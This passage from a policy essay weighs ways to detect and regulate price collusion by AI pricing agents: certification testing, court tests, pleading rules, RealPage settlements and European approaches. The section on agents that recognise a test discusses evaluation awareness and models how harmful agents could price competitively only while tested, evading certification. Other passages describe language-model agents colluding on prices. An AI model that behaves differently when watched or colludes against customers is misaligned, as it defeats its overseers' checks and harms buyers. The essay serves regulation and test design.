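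They do not say how much one certificate should cover. Narrow certificates would burden more harmless agents. If each covered one product in one region, a chain selling 200 products in ten regions would need 2,000 certificates. Even at $150 of computing per test, the earlier estimate for 500 runs of a cheap model, these would cost $300,000 before wages. Certifying a model for all uses would cost far less, but it would let more harmful agents through, because the same model could collude with some rivals and compete with others, as Lee found.

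Companies would bear the burden of proof before anyone had shown harm, which makes false positives more likely than under the other options. Testing would also delay updates. A company that revised its instructions every month and waited two weeks for each test could use its latest version only about half the time.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent could also pass by competing only while it is being tested. In December 2026 UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it, and these evaluations did not test pricing.

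Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 out of 10 for this kind of awareness in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5. A score that high means the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, which anyone relying on the test needs to know.

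The invented test from the error-cost calculation shows how much this could matter. It caught 90% of harmful agents and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless ones. Suppose that some harmful agents recognise the test and price competitively until it ends:

| Harmful agents that hide their behaviour | Harmful agents caught | Expected loss per case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.33 |
| 43% | 51% | 0.71 |
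| 75% | 22.5% | 1.00 |
| 96% | 4% | 1.19 |

Permitting everything results in a loss of 1.00, so the test stops being useful once three-quarters of harmful agents hide their behaviour. If 96% hid it, harmless agents would fail the test more often than harmful ones. The two published percentages only show the range, because nobody has measured how many pricing agents would hide their behaviour.

Examiners could build the test from a company's real sales records, so that it resembles ordinary work and the agent is less likely to recognise it as a test. Riemer and colleagues suggest looking for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity and then changing that activity to suppress them. This requires access to the model's internals, which a petrol station renting an agent would not have. It could also distort the result, since the researchers used a similar technique to make agents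 more or less collusive, so examiners would need to check that suppressing recognition did not itself change the prices.

Checking an agent after it is in use avoids part of the problem. An authority could compare the agent's market prices with its test results. It could also arrange for a cooperating shop to cut its price for a week and watch how the agent responds. To the agent, this would look like any other price cut.

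### Testing after a complaint

An authority can also wait until prices look suspicious before it tests a pricing program. In 2018 the economist Joseph Harrington proposed banning pricing programs with particular properties, whether or not their owners had agreed on anything. Investigators would look for a banned property by reading a program's code, or by feeding the program data and watching the prices it set. Companies would know what to avoid if researchers could first work out which properties cause collusion.

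Sethi argues that American courts could do something similar under the existing ban on agreements. On this view, choosing collusive software is an avoidable act, like the airlines' advance fare announcements, so it can turn lawful price-watching into an unlawful agreement. The plaintiff would have to show that the software was collusive, and the evidence would depend on how it worked:

- If programmers wrote the pricing rules, experts would read the code.
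- If the program learned its own strategy, experts would run a copy in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and see whether the program punished the cut.
- If competitors subscribed to the same service, economists would check whether subscribers' prices rose as more of the market joined, after allowing for changes in costs and demand.

The company could reply that its software was useful, and the plaintiff could answer that it would be just as useful without the collusive part. Sethi wants courts to use this shortened procedure because the full version is hard on plaintiffs. By one count, courts dismiss 97% of those full-version cases at the first step, where the plaintiff has to show harm to competition.

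Sethi uses a computer game to explain why experts should run a program that learned its own strategy. Researchers trained an AI on levels where a coin was always at the far end, and it seemed to have learned to collect the coin. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The remedy also depends on how the collusion arises. A court could order a company to switch off a program with collusive rules, and Amazon turned off Project Nessie several times during investigations. Deleting a program that learned to collude is less effective, because its replacement may also learn to collude. Sethi would instead stop such programs from seeing rivals' past prices, or build a penalty for collusion into their training. Subscribers to a collusive pricing service would have to leave it.

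### Would such a ban ever punish harmless software?

Sethi claims in the introduction that targeting these practices "generates no error costs", but later claims only a "relatively low risk of overdeterrence". If mistaken bans did no harm, F would be zero, and so would the threshold F/(F + H). An authority should then ban any program that might be harmful, and would have no reason to test it. The claim of no error costs can therefore hold only if the tests never flag a useful program.

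The test for shared pricing services can wrongly indicate coordination. Sethi says that subscribers' prices will rise with the number of subscribers only if the service is helping them coordinate. But suppose that both sellers in the standard simulated market have mistakenly been charging 1.30, which is below their most profitable price. One subscribes to a service that doesn't coordinate sellers and only finds the subscriber's most profitable price given what its rival charges, which is about 1.41. When the rival subscribes too, each seller's best price rises because the other now charges more, and both end up at the competitive price of 1.473. The first subscriber's price has therefore risen by about 5% because a second one joined.

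A court could look for this by checking what happened when the first seller subscribed. If the software was correcting a pricing mistake, that seller's price should have changed straight away. In the German petrol study, margins rose 29% only once both stations had adopted the software, which counts against that explanation. The evidence is more ambiguous in the lawsuit over RealPage's rent-setting software, where the court cited executives who described a shift from "heads in beds" to "price over volume". Landlords might make that shift because they expect their rivals to do the same, or because they had been charging too little.

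Simulated-market tests are more likely to miss collusion. Sethi would look for programs that reward high prices and punish low ones. But the most collusive agents in Lee's study seldom punished undercutting, so a test for punishment alone might clear them. Hiding past prices from these agents would not change their high opening prices either.

Sethi's more modest claim is easier to defend. Courts can probably identify some collusive software with few mistakes, especially when a company's own programmers wrote the pricing rules. They have much less evidence when a language model sets the prices.

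### Presumptions and pleading rules

Most of these tests need data that only the companies have, and under *Twombly* plaintiffs cannot demand it until their complaint plausibly alleges an agreement. California eased this requirement for claims under its own antitrust law with Assembly Bill 325, which took effect in January 2026. A complaint must still make an agreement plausible, but it no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Federal courts generally apply their own pleading rules even to state claims, so the change may matter mostly in California's courts.

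Riemer and colleagues describe the law as protecting plaintiffs who have no direct evidence of a conspiracy. It helps them start a case, but they still need to prove an agreement to win, so the law does not make tacit collusion illegal.

The law also prohibits using a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. The definition covers any method used by two or more people that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. It might cover two shops whose agents run on the same language model, but the shops would break this law only if they had also agreed to restrain trade or used coercion.

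Easier pleading leads to more lawsuits against both innocent and guilty companies. Suppose 45 more cases proceed, ten of them sound, and producing evidence costs the defendants $3 million per case. The total is $135 million, so the change is worthwhile if each sound case prevents more than $13.5 million of harm. Some innocent companies would also settle to avoid the $3 million, and no court would record those false positives.

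The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a federal bill that Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in 2024 and again in 2025, would change what plaintiffs have to prove. Courts would presume a price-fixing agreement when competitors share confidential information through a pricing algorithm to raise prices. The bill would also ban companies from giving an algorithm their competitors' confidential data, make them disclose when an algorithm sets their prices, and let the authorities audit the algorithm. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027.

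This presumption would greatly help plaintiffs in cases about shared services, where they can often show what data the software received but not what the competitors intended. It could wrongly apply to a service that uses confidential data only to forecast demand. But it would not apply to the two petrol stations if each had its own agent reading the sign across the road, because the bill targets the exchange of confidential data. The agents in most of the pricing experiments had no such data to exchange either.

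### Rent-setting software

New York went further for one industry, rental housing. Under a law that took effect in December 2025, landlords may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the advice of software that collects data on rents or leases from two or more landlords, analyses it and recommends terms. The ban applies even if the data are public. The state must show how the software works and that the landlord followed its recommendations, but need not prove that landlords talked to each other or that rents rose.

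RealPage sued to overturn the law. According to Sethi, the company argued in its complaint that the state could use the law against a landlord who sets rents with Microsoft Excel. The example exaggerates how the law would likely be enforced, but it shows a real drawback of a simple rule. A landlord who copies ten advertised rents into a program and asks for a suggestion is doing what landlords have always done by hand, and the program may well recommend undercutting the other ten.

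The federal case against RealPage shows how a court order can be narrower than this. The Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data, which its software used to recommend rents to all of them. According to the complaints that Sethi cites, RealPage had about 80% of the market for this kind of software after it bought its largest competitor for $300 million. In one Seattle neighbourhood, the ten property managers who controlled 70% of the apartments all used RealPage's software.

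RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025, without a trial or any admission of wrongdoing, under the department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025). The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) describes the main term as a ban on using competitively sensitive information in the software to set rents. RealPage may still train its models on landlords' confidential data, but only when the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that discouraged rent cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor.

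The limit on geographic detail is as important as the one on age, because even old data can show how a particular competitor behaves, but a statewide estimate reveals very little about the building next door. Neither limit stops the software from using publicly advertised rents. The settlement therefore makes it harder to coordinate through RealPage's confidential data but leaves coordination through public prices largely unrestricted.

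In its proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, the US Department of Justice (2026) refers to the RealPage judgment as already entered. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that another landlord, LivCor, settled with nine states for $7 million. Other state claims remain, and Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes how the states reject RealPage's argument that the federal settlement makes those claims moot.

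Renters brought a separate class action, and a federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover leases from October 2018 to November 2025, and the companies that settled deny wrongdoing, according to Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The Biden administration's Council of Economic Advisers estimated that the software cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023. If that is roughly right, the payments amount to less than a tenth of one year's harm, far too little to deter the conduct by themselves. Because the companies settled, no court has decided whether the estimate is right or whether the landlords broke the law.

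### European regulators

European authorities have mostly relied on existing law. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a company is as responsible for prices set by its algorithm as for those set by an employee. The EU's Court of Justice had already accepted a useful presumption in the 2016 *Eturas* case, in which a Lithuanian online booking system had told travel agencies that it would cap their discounts at 3%. The court held that national judges could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part in a concerted practice, unless they publicly objected, reported it or offered other evidence against the presumption, such as a record of regularly giving bigger discounts.

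The United Kingdom has a similar ban on agreements and concerted practices. In 2016 its Competition and Markets Authority fined an online poster seller that had agreed with a rival not to undercut it on Amazon and used repricing software to carry out the agreement. These precedents work well when people agree or a message passes between them, but they are much less helpful when two agents settle on a high price by watching each other.

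France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, addressed AI agents in its Opinion 26-A-05 of July 2026. Its *AI agents* reports that those it consulted raised the risk of algorithmic collusion, which could arise in online shopping if agents began to negotiate prices. The authority recommends enforcing existing law fully, trying non-binding guidance before new rules, and making any new rules at EU level. Most of those consulted preferred a stable framework, partly because new standards take a long time to develop and the technology changes quickly.

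Guidance is easy to issue and revise, so this is a reasonable way to avoid rules that soon go out of date. But it allows more false negatives in the meantime, because guidance cannot prohibit coordination that the law permits. The agents in the experiments also reached high prices without negotiating, so bargaining may be the wrong sign for an authority to wait for.

### Changing the market instead

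Some measures try to prevent coordination without requiring proof that any particular agent colluded. An authority could encourage competitors to use different software, or block a merger between software suppliers, as Sethi suggests. RealPage's purchase of its largest competitor shows why blocking mergers could matter. The authority would still have to show that the market would work better with more suppliers.

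Competing companies may find it hard to use different suppliers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic hold more than 84% of the market for AI agents, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. If four competing shops all buy from these three companies, at least two must share a supplier. The benefit is also uncertain. Lee's mixed markets were only slightly more competitive on average than markets where everyone used the same model, and one mixture was the most collusive of all. A rule requiring different suppliers could therefore impose costs on every company and achieve little.

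Limits on shared data have better support, because hiding past prices from one agent weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' study. But shops cannot hide their prices from competitors without hiding them from customers, so the limits are most practical for confidential data. Regulators should also be careful with rules on timing, because Perth's once-a-day rule helped petrol retailers coordinate.

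Riemer and colleagues doubt that technical measures such as random pricing or separately trained models could be the main safeguard, because their agents colluded despite considerable randomness. But the randomness in their experiments was in customers' demand, whereas random pricing would make the sellers' own prices less predictable.

### Comparing the options

The options differ in how easily lawmakers could undo them if they turned out to be mistaken:

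| Option | More likely error | Main cost | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification before use | False positives, and false negatives if agents recognise the test | Testing and delay for every user | Low once suppliers and examiners depend on it |
| Tests in court | False negatives, since few agents reach court | Experts and data for each case | Moderate, because precedents can last |
| Easier pleading, as in California | False positives, mostly as settlements | Producing evidence | Fairly high, by changing the statute |
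| Presumption from confidential data | False positives for useful forecasting services | Rebutting the presumption | Moderate |
| Ban on shared rent-setting software | False positives | Loss of useful software | Moderate |
| Data limits in a settlement | False negatives where prices are public | Monitoring and weaker forecasts | High, because a court can modify the order |
| More varied software | False negatives | Fewer economies of scale for suppliers | Low if it means breaking up a supplier |

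These ratings are judgements, since most of the options are too new for anyone to have measured their effects. Certification has the widest reach, because it alone would examine agents that use only public prices before they do harm. It also depends most on a test whose accuracy nobody knows.

An authority could measure that accuracy before making the test compulsory. It could test agents obtained through investigations and compare the results with what happened to margins when companies started using those agents. If margins rose as much with agents that passed as with agents that failed, the authority would know that the test did not work. It should choose some of the agents at random, because testing only suspicious agents would not show how often harmless ones fail.
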